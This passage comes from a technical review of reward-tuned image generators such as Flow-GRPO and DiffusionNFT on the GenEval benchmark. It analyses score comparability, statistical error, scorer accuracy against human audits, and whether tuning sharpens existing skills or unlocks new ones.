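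The score of 0.95 that Choi and colleagues report for DiffusionNFT may also reflect a stopping point. They compared methods by the time each took to reach that score, and found that their own method needed about 90 GPU-hours and Flow-GRPO needed 4.6 times as many.

Flow-GRPO is a training procedure that can be used with different rewards, and the two lowest Flow-GRPO scores come from models trained on PickScore rather than GenEval. These scores therefore don't measure how well the method raises GenEval when that is the goal. Savani and colleagues used GenEval's prompts with PickScore, which may be why their model scored 0.68 and the other 0.54.

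A model's scores on other tests can help identify which version a paper evaluated. Wang and colleagues list DiffusionNFT with 0.88 on GenEval, 0.89 on text rendering and 23.63 on PickScore. On text rendering, the version trained only on GenEval scores 0.36, while the five-reward version scores 0.91. The five-reward version also scores 23.80 on PickScore. Wang and colleagues therefore almost certainly tested the five-reward version, so the fair comparison for their 0.88 is that version's 0.94 on GenEval, not the GenEval-only version's 0.98.

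That still leaves 6 points unexplained. The number of sampling steps is an unlikely cause, since it had little effect on the scores in Zhang and Liu's test. Resolution is a more likely cause, because DiffusionNFT was trained on 512-pixel images and Wang and colleagues tested it at 1024, but nobody has isolated its effect. Flow-GRPO's 0.92 in Wang and colleagues' test is easier to explain, since Zhang and Liu got 0.94 when they re-scored the released model.

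The same comparison by Wang and colleagues also compares unlike models. Their Flow-GRPO row closely matches the best scores of three separate Flow-GRPO models, each tuned on one reward, while their DiffusionNFT row appears to describe a single model tuned on five. Flow-GRPO scores higher on GenEval in that comparison, 0.92 to 0.88, but DiffusionNFT scores higher when both methods train on GenEval alone, 0.98 to 0.95. Training on several rewards seems to lower GenEval scores by about 0.04, with DiffusionNFT dropping from 0.98 to 0.94 and PromptRL from 0.97 to 0.93. The images score better on other measures, but a table of GenEval scores doesn't show that.

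Flow-GRPO's highest GenEval score, 0.97, comes from a different model than the usually quoted 0.95, though both were trained on the GenEval reward. The 0.97 model scores 0.30 on text rendering, against 0.66 for the 0.95 model and 0.59 for the base model. Its PickScore of 21.78 is also below the base model's 22.34, while the 0.95 model's is slightly above it. Comparing GenEval scores alone would therefore favor the model that does worse on text rendering and PickScore.

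### Is 0.97 better than 0.95?

Suppose two papers match on every item in the checklist, and one reports 0.95 and the other 0.97, as He and colleagues do for Flow-GRPO and their own method. The gap could still be luck, because each score comes from a limited number of random images. GenEval's standard protocol draws four images for each of 553 prompts, or 2,212 in total. If every image is an independent trial with success rate $p$, the standard error of the score is

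$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{2212}}.$$

This gives a standard error of 0.0046 for a score of 0.95 and 0.0036 for 0.97. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.0059. The difference of 0.02 is therefore about 3.4 standard errors, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons.

But images for the same prompt are not independent. The tuned model draws "a purple bear" as a toy every time, so four images of it give little more information than one. In the extreme case, where all four images always pass or fail together, the test has only 553 independent results. The standard error of the difference then doubles to 0.0118, and the gap is 1.7 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap this large about once in eleven comparisons.

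Images of the same prompt are partly correlated. If $\rho$ is that correlation and $m$ is the number of images per prompt, the variance of the mean score is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the images were independent. Zhang and Liu computed their confidence intervals by resampling prompts, and those intervals imply a $\rho$ of roughly one third for the tuned model. With four images per prompt, the factor is about 2 and the gap between the scores is about 2.4 standard errors, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a difference.

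Rounding adds some more uncertainty, since scores printed as 0.95 and 0.97 could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03 apart. At this correlation, generating 32 images per prompt instead of four shrinks the standard error by only about a sixth, because the test still uses the same 553 prompts. Adding new prompts would reduce the standard error more.

This analysis assumes that the prompts represent a larger class of similar requests. For someone who cares only about these 553 prompts, only the random seeds vary, and 3.4 standard errors is, if anything, too low. Claims that one model is better at compositional prompts in general need the more cautious figure.

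The calculation also covers only the two finished networks, while researchers usually want to show that one training method beats another. That requires training with each method several times using different random seeds, since a second run might score a point or two higher or lower. Hardly anyone has done this for GenEval. Zhang and Liu say they used one seed per run. Wang and Pang ran two seeds, but only for a comparison on PickScore. The main tables of He and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, Choi and colleagues and Savani and colleagues give one GenEval score per method, with no spread across training runs. A lead of 0.02 between two methods may therefore come from the choice of seed.

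The gain from 0.64 to 0.94 is about 13 standard errors even if all images of a prompt pass or fail together, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. A second training run would have to score 30 points lower to cancel it.

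## How accurate the scorer is, and what that does to a near-perfect score

Generating more images reduces the role of luck in a GenEval score but doesn't correct the scorer's mistakes. The score is the share of images that the detector and the colour classifier accept. It matches the share of images that are actually correct only if those two networks make few mistakes, or if their mistakes happen to cancel out. Researchers have compared GenEval with human judgments on a large scale twice, in 2023 and 2025, and GenEval did much worse in the second comparison.

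### The original validation in 2023

Ghosh and colleagues tested their scorer on 1,200 images. A third came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a third from IF-XL, and a third were existing web images found by searching the LAION-5B dataset. For each image, five crowd workers listed the objects they saw, noted the number, colours and position of the objects named in the prompt, and rated from 1 to 4 how well the image matched the prompt.

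GenEval agreed with the annotators on 83% of the images, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88%. On the 860 images where all five annotators gave the same verdict, GenEval agreed with them 91% of the time. Agreement varied by skill:

| Skill | GenEval and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95% | 99% |
| Two objects | 80% | 87% |
| Counting | 82% | 90% |
| Colours | 81% | 85% |
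| Position | 82% | 80% |
| Attribute binding | 80% | 85% |

On position, which supplies the largest part of Flow-GRPO's gain, GenEval agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. The 95% agreement on single objects is weaker evidence of accuracy, because almost all of those images were correct and a scorer that passed every image would have done about as well. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about zero for that skill.

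Ghosh and colleagues also used the annotations to choose some of GenEval's settings. For example, raising the detector's confidence threshold to 0.9 on counting prompts lifted kappa from 0.37 to 0.65. They checked that the choice held up on annotations left out of the fitting, but all the annotated images came from the same three sources, so the settings suit images like those that generators made in 2023.

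Even then, the scorer gave lower scores than people did. The annotators' scores were 0.42 for the web pictures, 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 0.72 for IF-XL, while GenEval's were 0.35, 0.50 and 0.61. The gaps of 7 to 11 points are rough, because people judged images for only 100 prompts and the GenEval scores cover all 553.

### The audit in 2025

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in December 2025 with eight generators. Each generated one image for each of the 553 prompts. Six of them, which their developers had trained to work with prompt rewriting, also generated a second set from longer versions of the prompts. Three annotators judged each of the 7,742 images and were unanimous on 85% of them.

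Under the instructions, an odd picture could still count as correct. A toothbrush floating above a bus was fine because it matched the prompt. A burger counted as a sandwich. "Above" could mean higher in the scene or higher in the picture, so a couch seen from overhead with a cup on it satisfied "a couch below a cup".

The gap in this table is the human score minus the GenEval score, in points.

| Generator | People | GenEval | Gap | People, rewritten prompts | GenEval, rewritten prompts | Gap, rewritten prompts |
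|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42.5 | 44.8 | −2.4 | | | |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.6 | 53.5 | 3.1 | | | |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 75.2 | 69.8 | 5.4 | 85.9 | 79.2 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 77.0 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 92.8 | 82.5 | 10.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 73.1 | 62.9 | 10.1 | 95.3 | 79.6 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 87.7 | 78.8 | 8.9 | 95.1 | 86.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 92.4 | 81.4 | 11.0 | 94.8 | 87.2 | 7.6 |
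| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 93.1 | 75.4 | 17.7 | 96.7 | 82.1 | 14.6 |

For the two oldest generators, GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores. For every newer generator, they were too low, by up to 17.7 points. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, in which the scorer stays fixed while the images change, and its agreement with people declines.

The errors also change the ranking. Without rewriting, Gemini came first in the human scores but third on GenEval, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel. With rewriting, the last four generators in the table got between 94.8 and 96.7 from people and between 79.6 and 87.2 on GenEval. Each human score is based on 553 images and has a standard error of just under a point, so the audit can't establish which of the four is best. Differences of several points between strong generators can therefore come entirely from the scorer.

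Human scores also depend on the set-up. Both studies tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, and people scored it 57% in 2023 and 42.5% in 2025. The 2023 figure covers only 100 prompts, but a 14-point difference is still large, and the way the two studies asked their questions probably explains some of it.

### Why the detector rejects correct images

Mask2Former learned its categories from COCO's photographs, and it does worse when an object appears in an unfamiliar setting. COCO mostly shows dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. In examples from Kamath and colleagues, the detector recognizes a dining table generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a confidence of 0.91, but labels one by Bagel, a newer generator, as a bench. The detector also labels Bagel's toothbrush above a bus as a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes appear in bathrooms and hands, while things in the sky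 are often birds.

Geometry causes other errors. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a suitcase under a table, where the two boxes overlap heavily. Suppose both objects stand on the floor and the camera faces them. If the table's box is $H$ high and the suitcase's is $h$, their centres are $(H-h)/2$ apart, and GenEval's rule requires more than $0.1(H+h)$. The image passes only if

$$h < \tfrac{2}{3}H.$$

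A suitcase taller than two thirds of the table fails, although nobody would dispute that it is under the table.

Some failures come from COCO's categories. For example, the images of the purple toy bear all passed when Zhang and Liu scored them against the class "teddy bear" instead of "bear". Other prompts are ambiguous. The base model draws "a brown orange" in the usual orange colour, which is arguably a real mistake. For "a black kite and a green bear", the Flow-GRPO model draws a bird of prey, which is a fair reading of "kite".

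Colour and style also cause scoring errors. If an object has holes, the mask can include the background that shows through them, so the colour classifier judges the wrong pixels. Ghosh and colleagues (2023) noted this problem, and also that the detector can merge the boxes of overlapping objects of the same kind and performs poorly on clip art. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) found that detection is also poor in newer images whose artistic style is rare or absent in the detector's training data.

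### A second look at the failures

One audit suggests that the scorer can be responsible for more of a strong system's failures than the generator. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a method that checks an image against the parts of its prompt, then edits or redraws it until it passes, without training the generator. The method's images scored 90.0% on GenEval, with 227 failures. Mun and colleagues showed those failures to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, which classified 190 of them (84%) as satisfying the prompt.

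Of the images that GenEval failed, GPT-5.5 accepted all 16 on two-object prompts, 32 of 36 on position, 35 of 41 on counting, 75 of 90 on attribute binding and 29 of 41 on colours. GenEval had found only three of four microwaves in one image and had classified a red apple as pink in another. The failures it assigned were most often justified on colour prompts, where GPT-5.5 accepted the lowest share.

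The judge here was another network, and Mun and colleagues didn't report having people check its verdicts. They also examined only images that GenEval had marked as failures, so the audit can't show how many wrong images GenEval passed.

### The highest score a perfect generator could get

Three quantities determine a GenEval score. Let $p$ be the share of a generator's images that are really correct, $T$ the share of its correct images that the scorer passes, and $F$ the share of its wrong images that the scorer passes. The observed score is

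$$S = pT + (1-p)F.$$

A generator that never makes a mistake has $p = 1$ and scores $T$, so $T$ is its ceiling. For Gemini without rewriting, the human score gives $p = 0.931$ and the GenEval score gives $S = 0.754$. The audit doesn't report $F$, but it can't be below zero, so

$$T \le \frac{0.754}{0.931} = 0.81.$$

GenEval therefore failed at least 19% of Gemini's correct images. If Gemini had made no mistakes but kept drawing the same way, it would have scored 0.81 at most. The same calculation gives ceilings of 0.86 for FLUX.1-dev, 0.88 for Qwen-Image, 0.90 for Bagel and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and 0.93 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The EPIC audit gives a similar figure. Its failure counts imply four images per prompt, or 2,212 in total, of which GenEval passed 1,985. If GPT-5.5 was right that 190 of the failed images were correct, GenEval passed at most 1,985 of 2,175 correct images,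 or 91%.

The 2023 study also reports agreement, from which $F$ can be estimated. Agreement is $pT + (1-p)(1-F)$, and subtracting the score from it leaves $(1-p)(1-2F)$. Averaged over the three image sources, agreement was 0.83, the human score 0.57 and the GenEval score 0.49, which gives $F \approx 0.10$ and $T \approx 0.78$. These estimates are rough because they mix figures from 100 prompts with figures from 553, and because people disagreed with each other on many of the images.

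The formula also shows that part of the growing gap in the 2025 audit would appear even if the scorer's error rates stayed the same. Suppose the scorer always passes 90% of correct images and 10% of wrong ones. For a weak generator, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A strong generator makes few wrong images, so the scorer passes too few of them by mistake to offset the correct images it rejects. At these rates, GenEval would overrate Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 1.5 points and underrate Gemini by 8.6. The same rates reproduce the audit's gaps to within 2.5 points for six of the eight generators. The exceptions are FLUX.1-dev and Gemini, whose images the scorer must have judged less accurately than these rates assume.

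Some developers already discount GenEval scores for these reasons. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which improves a model through corrective feedback and never trains on GenEval scores, cites the Gemini result and argues that a score below 0.95 does not necessarily mean the images are wrong as often as the score implies. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on a family of image generators, includes GenEval scores only for reference, because they differ so much from human preference. It lists 0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 0.87 for Qwen-Image.

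### What a tuned model's 0.95 implies

The score $S$ is a weighted average of $T$ and $F$, so $T$ must be at least as high as $S$, assuming that GenEval passes correct images at least as often as wrong ones. The Flow-GRPO model scores 0.95, so the scorer passes at least 95% of its correct images. It passes at most 81% of Gemini's correct images.

So the detector seems to accept the tuned model's correct images more readily than other generators' correct images, but this is an inference from two separate sets of measurements, and it has several limits. Gemini's images look different from those of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which was not among the eight generators. That model's closest relatives in the audit have ceilings of 0.90 and 0.93, which leaves a difference of only 2 to 5 points. The human verdicts also contain errors, and an annotator who accepts a wrong image makes the scorer look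 too strict. Kamath and colleagues don't say whether any of the eight had been through reward tuning, and Zhang and Liu studied the tuned model but had no people judge its images.

The tuned model's pictures suggest why the detector scores them highly. Given "a dog right of a tie", the base model usually draws a dog wearing a tie. Zhang and Liu found that the tuned model draws the dog and the tie apart, on a plain background, in nearly the same composition each time. Two separate objects on a plain background are about the easiest case for an object detector. They are also easy for a person to judge, and in this example the tuned model's picture is the correct one.

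Reward tuning isn't the only way to get such a high $T$. Mun and colleagues also tested FLUX.2-Klein-9B, an untuned generator that scores 85.0% by itself, by drawing 32 images for each prompt and keeping the one that NVILA, a vision-language model, rated highest. This raised the GenEval score to 96.4%, so the scorer must have passed at least 96% of the correct images among those kept. Selecting clear images with a model other than GenEval's detector raised $T$ as much as reward tuning did, so a high $T$ doesn't prove that a generator has learned to exploit that detector.

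The formula also limits how much of the gain could be false. In the 2025 audit, people scored Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large about 1.08 and 1.11 times as high as GenEval did. If the same holds for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its score of 0.63 corresponds to a true rate of 0.68 to 0.70. If the tuned model's true rate were still 0.70, it could score 0.95 only if the scorer passed every correct image and 83% of the wrong ones, compared with roughly 10% of wrong ones in 2023. Even if the scorer passed half of the tuned model's wrong images, the true rate would be at least 0.90. On these assumptions, the real gain is about 20 to 32 points, so most of the published 32-point gain is real.

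### What two more points can mean

A difference of 0.02 between two tuned models is much harder to interpret. Here are three ways a score could rise from 0.95 to 0.97, using invented numbers and assuming a scorer that passes 20% of wrong images.

| What people would see | True rate before | True rate after | $T$ before | $T$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many mistakes | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
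| No change | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.985 |
| Slightly more mistakes | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.965 | 0.994 |

The EPIC audit makes the first case look less likely. Suppose that, as in that audit, 84% of a tuned model's failures are correct images that GenEval rejected. At a score of 0.95, failures account for 5 points, and real mistakes for 0.8 of those. Correcting all the real mistakes would raise the score to 0.958, so the other 1.2 points of a rise to 0.97 would have to come from already correct images that the detector now accepts. The tuned model's failures may include a larger share of real mistakes than EPIC's did, but only an audit of its own images can show whether they do.

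Such an audit would be cheap. At a score of 0.95, the standard 2,212 images include about 111 failures, and people can judge all of them. They also need to judge a random sample of the images that passed, which neither the EPIC audit nor the published gaps can replace. If people accept a share $a$ of the passed images and a share $b$ of the failed ones, the true rate is

$$p = S\,a + (1-S)\,b.$$

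Suppose people accept 291 of 300 images that the scorer passed (97%) and 84% of those it failed. Then $p = 0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.84 = 0.96$, with a standard error of about one point. That is precise enough to confirm a gain of 20 points or more over the base model. To detect a two-point difference between two tuned models at two standard errors, people would have to judge roughly 600 passed images from each.

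## Separating new ability from better odds

Most of the 32-point gain remains after accounting for the scorer's mistakes, so the tuned model does get more prompts right on the first attempt. Training may have made correct images more common on prompts that the base model already solved occasionally, or it may have taught the model to solve prompts that the base model couldn't. Generating many images per prompt, rather than one, can show which happened, because extra attempts only help a model that is sometimes right.

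### Counting attempts with pass@k

Zhang and Liu applied this test to the released Flow-GRPO model using pass@k, a measure developed for code-writing models. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ images generated for a prompt is correct, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 0.50 on a benchmark of two prompts. Model A always solves one prompt and never the other, while model B solves each half the time. With eight attempts per prompt, A still scores 0.50 and B scores above 0.99.

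To estimate pass@k for a prompt, an evaluator generates $n$ images, counts the $m$ correct ones and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ images picked at random from the $n$ include no correct image. Suppose 2 of 32 images are correct and $k = 8$. The eight picks miss one correct image with probability 24/32 and the other with probability 23/31, given that they missed the first. The product is 0.56, so pass@8 is 0.44. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-2/32)^8$, gives 0.40. Its estimates are too low on average because it treats the measured rate of 2 in 32 as exact.

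The next step is to find how many attempts the base model needs to match a single attempt by the tuned model. On counting prompts, for example, the tuned model's pass@1 is 0.94, and the base model reaches that level with eight attempts, so one tuned image is worth eight base images. Zhang and Liu call a skill sharpened if the base model catches up within 32 attempts and pass@32 rises by at most 0.02 after tuning. They call it unlocked if 32 attempts are not enough, and mixed in all other cases. Sharpening and unlocking should also differ in other ways:

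| Measurement | Sharpening | Unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| pass@32 after tuning | barely changes | rises |
| Zero-coverage prompts | stay unsolved | the tuned model often solves them |
| A prompt's success rate after tuning | depends on its rate before | does not depend on it |
| Picking the best of several base images with the same scorer | reproduces the gain | does not |

A zero-coverage prompt here is one that the base model never solves in 32 images. The base model may still be able to solve it, since zero successes in 32 images only means, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below 9%. Zero successes in 128 images lowers that limit to 2.3%.

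The same question is in dispute for language models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a base model, but only pass@1 when it started from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

### The gain by skill

The results by skill are based on the strict pass rule, using the images that Zhang and Liu graded under both rules. Both models started from the same 32 random seeds on each prompt. Zhang and Liu also generated 128 images with the base model for every position prompt and for the 16 other zero-coverage prompts.

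| Skill | Base pass@1 | Base pass@32 | Tuned pass@1 | Tuned pass@32 | Base images worth one tuned image | Zero-coverage prompts solved at least once after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 | none to solve |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 | 1 of 1 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 | 1 of 4 |
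| Position | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.00 | more than 32 | 31 of 31 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 8 | 9 of 10 |
| All prompts | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 31 | 43 of 47 |

The whole-benchmark figure of 31 base images does not hold for any individual skill. Five skills need between 4 and 10, and position needs more than anyone sampled.

For single objects, two objects, counting and colours, training raised the success rate on prompts the base model could already solve. The base model had solved 347 of the 353 prompts in these skills at least once in 32 images, so only six were left for training to newly solve. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach counting.

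On position prompts, by contrast, the base model's pass@k rises slowly, from 0.16 with one image to 0.48 with eight and 0.89 with 128, which is still below the tuned model's 0.94 with one. The 31 zero-coverage prompts are ordinary, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", and the tuned model solves them 93% of the time. The base model still had not solved 11 of them after 128 images. One was "a knife right of a suitcase", which the tuned model got right in 31 of 32 images.

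The base model struggles mainly with layout on these prompts. Across all position prompts, it draws both objects exactly once in 40% of images and arranges them correctly in 39% of those. For left and right, it arranges them correctly in 21%, no better than picking one of the four directions at random. The tuned model draws both objects in 96% of images and arranges them correctly in 98% of those. On the 31 zero-coverage prompts, the base model draws both objects in 28% of its 128 images and arranges them correctly in 5% of those.

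Zhang and Liu give most weight to results on individual prompts. The tuned model's success rate depends strongly on the base model's success rate for the other skills, but hardly at all for position prompts.

| Correct base images out of 32 | Tuned success rate, position | Tuned success rate, other five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
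| 17–32 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The formula for the ideal tuned model allows a rough check. With an all-or-nothing reward, ideal tuning multiplies the odds of a correct image by the same factor on every prompt. On the 69 position prompts that the base model could solve, the success rate rose from 23% to 95%, which multiplies the odds by about 64. On the 31 zero-coverage prompts, 1.4% of the base model's images were correct (56 of 3,968). Multiplying those odds by 64 would give a success rate of 48%, but the tuned model reached 93%. The real reward gives partial credit, so these numbers are approximate, but the gap is too large for reweighting alone to explain well.

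Attribute binding is mixed. Eight images from the base model are as likely to include a success as one from the tuned model, as expected from sharpening, but pass@32 rises from 0.90 to 0.98. The tuned model solves nine of the ten zero-coverage prompts at least once, though its average success rate on the ten is only 0.24. Under the official rule, attribute binding counts as sharpened, since six of the ten prompts had failed only because of extra objects. The labels for the other five skills stay the same.

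### Three ways to divide the gain

The tuned model gained 41 points under the strict rule. Zhang and Liu divide this gain in three ways, which give quite different impressions of how much of it is new ability.

When the gain is divided by prompt, 85% comes from prompts that the base model solved at least once in 32 images, and 15% comes from zero-coverage prompts, which it never solved in those images. This split makes new ability look small because a position prompt with one lucky base image counts as already solvable, even if the tuned model now gets it right nine times in ten. The split also depends on how many images the evaluator generates. After 128 base images, only 19 of the 47 zero-coverage prompts were still unsolved, and the tuned model's success on those 19 accounts for about 5% of the gain.

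Position accounts for 35% of the gain and the other five skills for 65%. This split counts the whole position gain as new ability, although part of it comes from drawing both objects, an existing skill that tuning improved.

Someone could get part of the gain from the base model by drawing several images and keeping the best one. To measure how much, each prompt is credited with the lower of the base model's pass@k (the chance that at least one of k images is correct) and the tuned model's success rate. Selection recovers 59% of the gain with four images, 73% with eight, and 85% with 32. With eight images, it recovers 90% of the gain on the other five skills but only 41% on position. Selecting from eight images can't supply about 11 of the 41 points gained, and about 8 of those 11 are on position prompts.

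The selection figure is the most useful for deciding whether to tune a model or generate more images. The recoverable part of the gain is still a real improvement, because a user who asks for four cows usually looks at the first image, and tuning raised the chance that it is right from 55% to 94% on counting prompts. Getting the same result from the base model takes eight times the computation and a reliable way to pick the right image.

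Selection takes much more compute per picture. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured 1.75 seconds per image on an A100 chip for either model, and 28.7 seconds to draw 16 images and pick one. Flow-GRPO's GenEval training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so tuning uses less total compute than selection after about 267,000 prompts.

### How one training run could do both

Zhang and Liu propose that sharpening happens within a prompt and unlocking happens across prompts.

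Within a prompt, Flow-GRPO can only learn from differences among the 24 images it compares. If the base model solves a position prompt 16% of the time, a group with no correct image comes up in only 1.5% of cases. At a success rate of 1.4%, it comes up in 71%. Such a group can still teach the model to draw both objects, because that earns partial credit. But every wrong arrangement of two correctly drawn objects earns the same reward, so the group teaches nothing about layout. The network also can't try more varied images when all its attempts fail, because the amount of noise added at each step is a fixed setting. (A language model can learn to vary its answers more.)

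Updates from every prompt change the same network. If the base model fails on many position prompts because it gives little weight to words like "left of", then successes on "a cow left of an umbrella" can also help with "a cup left of a bench". This requires enough prompts with the same weakness, some successes among them, and a large share of the training data. Position prompts meet all three conditions and make up 41% of the training file. The purple bear prompt does not meet them, because training on other prompts doesn't teach the model that "bear" shouldn't mean a toy, and the KL penalty discourages changing that.

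Two other experiments are consistent with this account. On 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar had the tuned model draw the first 8 of 40 steps and the base model the rest. This kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept only 30%. The early steps set the picture's broad layout, which the base model gets wrong on position prompts.

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is It the Agent or the Retry?*, tried to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by selection alone. They drew four images for each of 2,000 prompts from Flow-GRPO's training set and fine-tuned the model on those that passed GenEval's rules. It scored 0.733 on GenEval, compared with 0.729 after training on randomly chosen images for the same prompts and 0.939 for the Flow-GRPO model. On easy prompts, the accepted images differed little from the rest, and about a fifth of the prompts produced no accepted image. Flow-GRPO keeps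 drawing new images from the model as it improves, which probably explains part of its advantage.

The explanation is only partly tested. Zhang and Liu didn't measure whether updates from different position prompts push the network in the same direction. Position also had the most training data and the most room to improve, so we can't use the released models to separate those causes from a shared weakness. In Zhang and Liu's own small training runs, better odds came before any new coverage, as they had predicted.

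### What people find among the base model's images

Zhang and Liu also selected images with the detector behind the training reward, and no person checked the results. Errors add up over many attempts, so if a scorer wrongly passes 1% of incorrect images, a prompt that the model can never solve will have a pass@128 of 0.72. The base model's 0.89 on position could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, because the detector rejects some correct images.

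Bhatnagar tested the same released model with human labels on 398 new prompts. Of these, 258 ask for harder combinations of COCO objects, such as three coloured things at once, and 140 use everyday objects outside COCO. Three people who were not authors labelled the images without knowing which model had made them. In one check, a person looked through up to eight base images until one was correct. On the 319 prompts that don't specify a position, at least one of three base images was correct for 76.2% of prompts, about the same as a single tuned image (75.9%). On the 79 prompts that specify a position, the person found a correct image among eight for 51.9% of prompts, while a single tuned image was correct for 92.4%.

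In other checks, a program chose the base image and people judged the choice. In this table, a "perfect picker" chooses an image that two automatic judges both accept, if one exists. The other pickers are vision-language models with 8 or 38 billion parameters that answer one yes-or-no question about each image. The last two columns give the chosen base image's lead over one tuned image, in points.

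| Who chooses | Base images | Without a position | With a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion model, first check | 16 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8-billion model, second check | 16 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion model | 16 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Perfect picker | 8 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Perfect picker | 32 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person | 8 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The GenEval detector therefore does not explain the split between position and everything else. The prompts still follow GenEval's templates, which may favour the tuned model, and one person looking at a series of base images may judge them too leniently.

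The automatic judges misjudged the gap in opposite directions. In human ratings over all 398 prompts, the base image chosen by the 8-billion-parameter model scored 5.5 points below a single tuned image. It scored 10.8 points below with a detector-based judge and 0.5 points above with a VQA judge. The detector accepted 89.7% of the tuned model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct base images. GenEval's own code was equally biased toward the tuned model's correct images on the COCO prompts. The VQA judge passed 34.7% of the wrong base images but only 18.8% of the wrong tuned ones, probably because the model that chose the base images is similar to the judge and had already favoured images with mistakes that such models overlook.

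Within 128 attempts per model, the tuned model solved 20 prompts that the base model did not, and the base model solved 3 that the tuned model did not. For each of these 20, Bhatnagar then drew 1,024 images from the base model, which solved half of the prompts. Most of the rest combine a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". For some "unlocked" prompts, then, tuning raised the success rate from about one in several hundred to something a user would notice. For others, the base model has not yet succeeded.

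### How much selection can recover

Best-of-k selection is a fair baseline for any reward-tuned model, but the picker limits what it can achieve. Xu and colleagues work out that limit for a system that keeps drawing until the picker accepts an image. If $q$ is the base model's success rate on a prompt, and the picker accepts a share $\tau_1$ of correct images and $\tau_0$ of wrong ones, the final success rate $p$ after unlimited attempts satisfies

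$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\tau_1}{\tau_0}.$$

The best picker tested accepted correct images 6 to 18 times as often as wrong ones, while a general-purpose picker accepted them only 1.4 to 2.4 times as often. With a ratio of 18, picking can raise the success rate to 95% on a prompt that the base model solves half the time, but only to about 20% on a prompt that it solves 1.4% of the time, however many images the system generates.

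Their results on the official GenEval prompts fit this. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.678 with one image and 0.799 with up to four attempts and the better picker. Choosing the best of four with GenEval's scorer gave 0.860, below the 0.939 that Flow-GRPO scored with one image. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that one image from a tuned model matches or beats best-of-N selection on GenEval.

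Position scores stay low after selection on other generators too. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) gave FLUX.1-dev eight times the usual computation and kept the images that human-preference scorers rated highest. Scores rose from 0.78 to 0.94 on two-object prompts and from 0.70 to 0.83 on counting, but only from 0.18 to 0.26 on position.

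### Other models and text rendering

The number of base images that one tuned image is worth depends on the prompts as well as the model. With a perfect picker, Bhatnagar finds an average of 7.5 for Flow-GRPO on harder prompts, compared with 31 on GenEval. The tuned model is right on only 68% of the harder prompts, so the base model has less to match. The figure is 5.2 for DiffusionNFT and 6.4 for a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned with Flow-GRPO, though only automatic judges graded those images.

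Liu and colleagues also released a Flow-GRPO model trained to write text in images, with a text-reading program as the scorer. Zhang and Liu tested it on 200 prompts outside its training set and counted an image as correct only if the program read the text back exactly. The success rate rose from 0.19 to 0.64, a rate the base model reaches when given 12 attempts per prompt. But pass@32, the share of prompts with at least one correct image in 32 attempts, also rose, from 0.79 to 0.97. The tuned model wrote 37 of the 42 strings that the base model had failed to write in 32 attempts. Longer strings gained the most. The improvement in text rendering is therefore a mixture of sharpening and unlocking.

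A tuned model's advantage can also shrink when users draw many images per prompt. Zhang and Liu found that reinforcement learning made the images for a given prompt about a third less varied, even among correct ones, so further attempts tend to repeat what the model has already drawn. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, warn that the gain can shrink or reverse on difficult prompts. On GenEval, the tuned model still led by 0.99 to 0.92 at 32 images.

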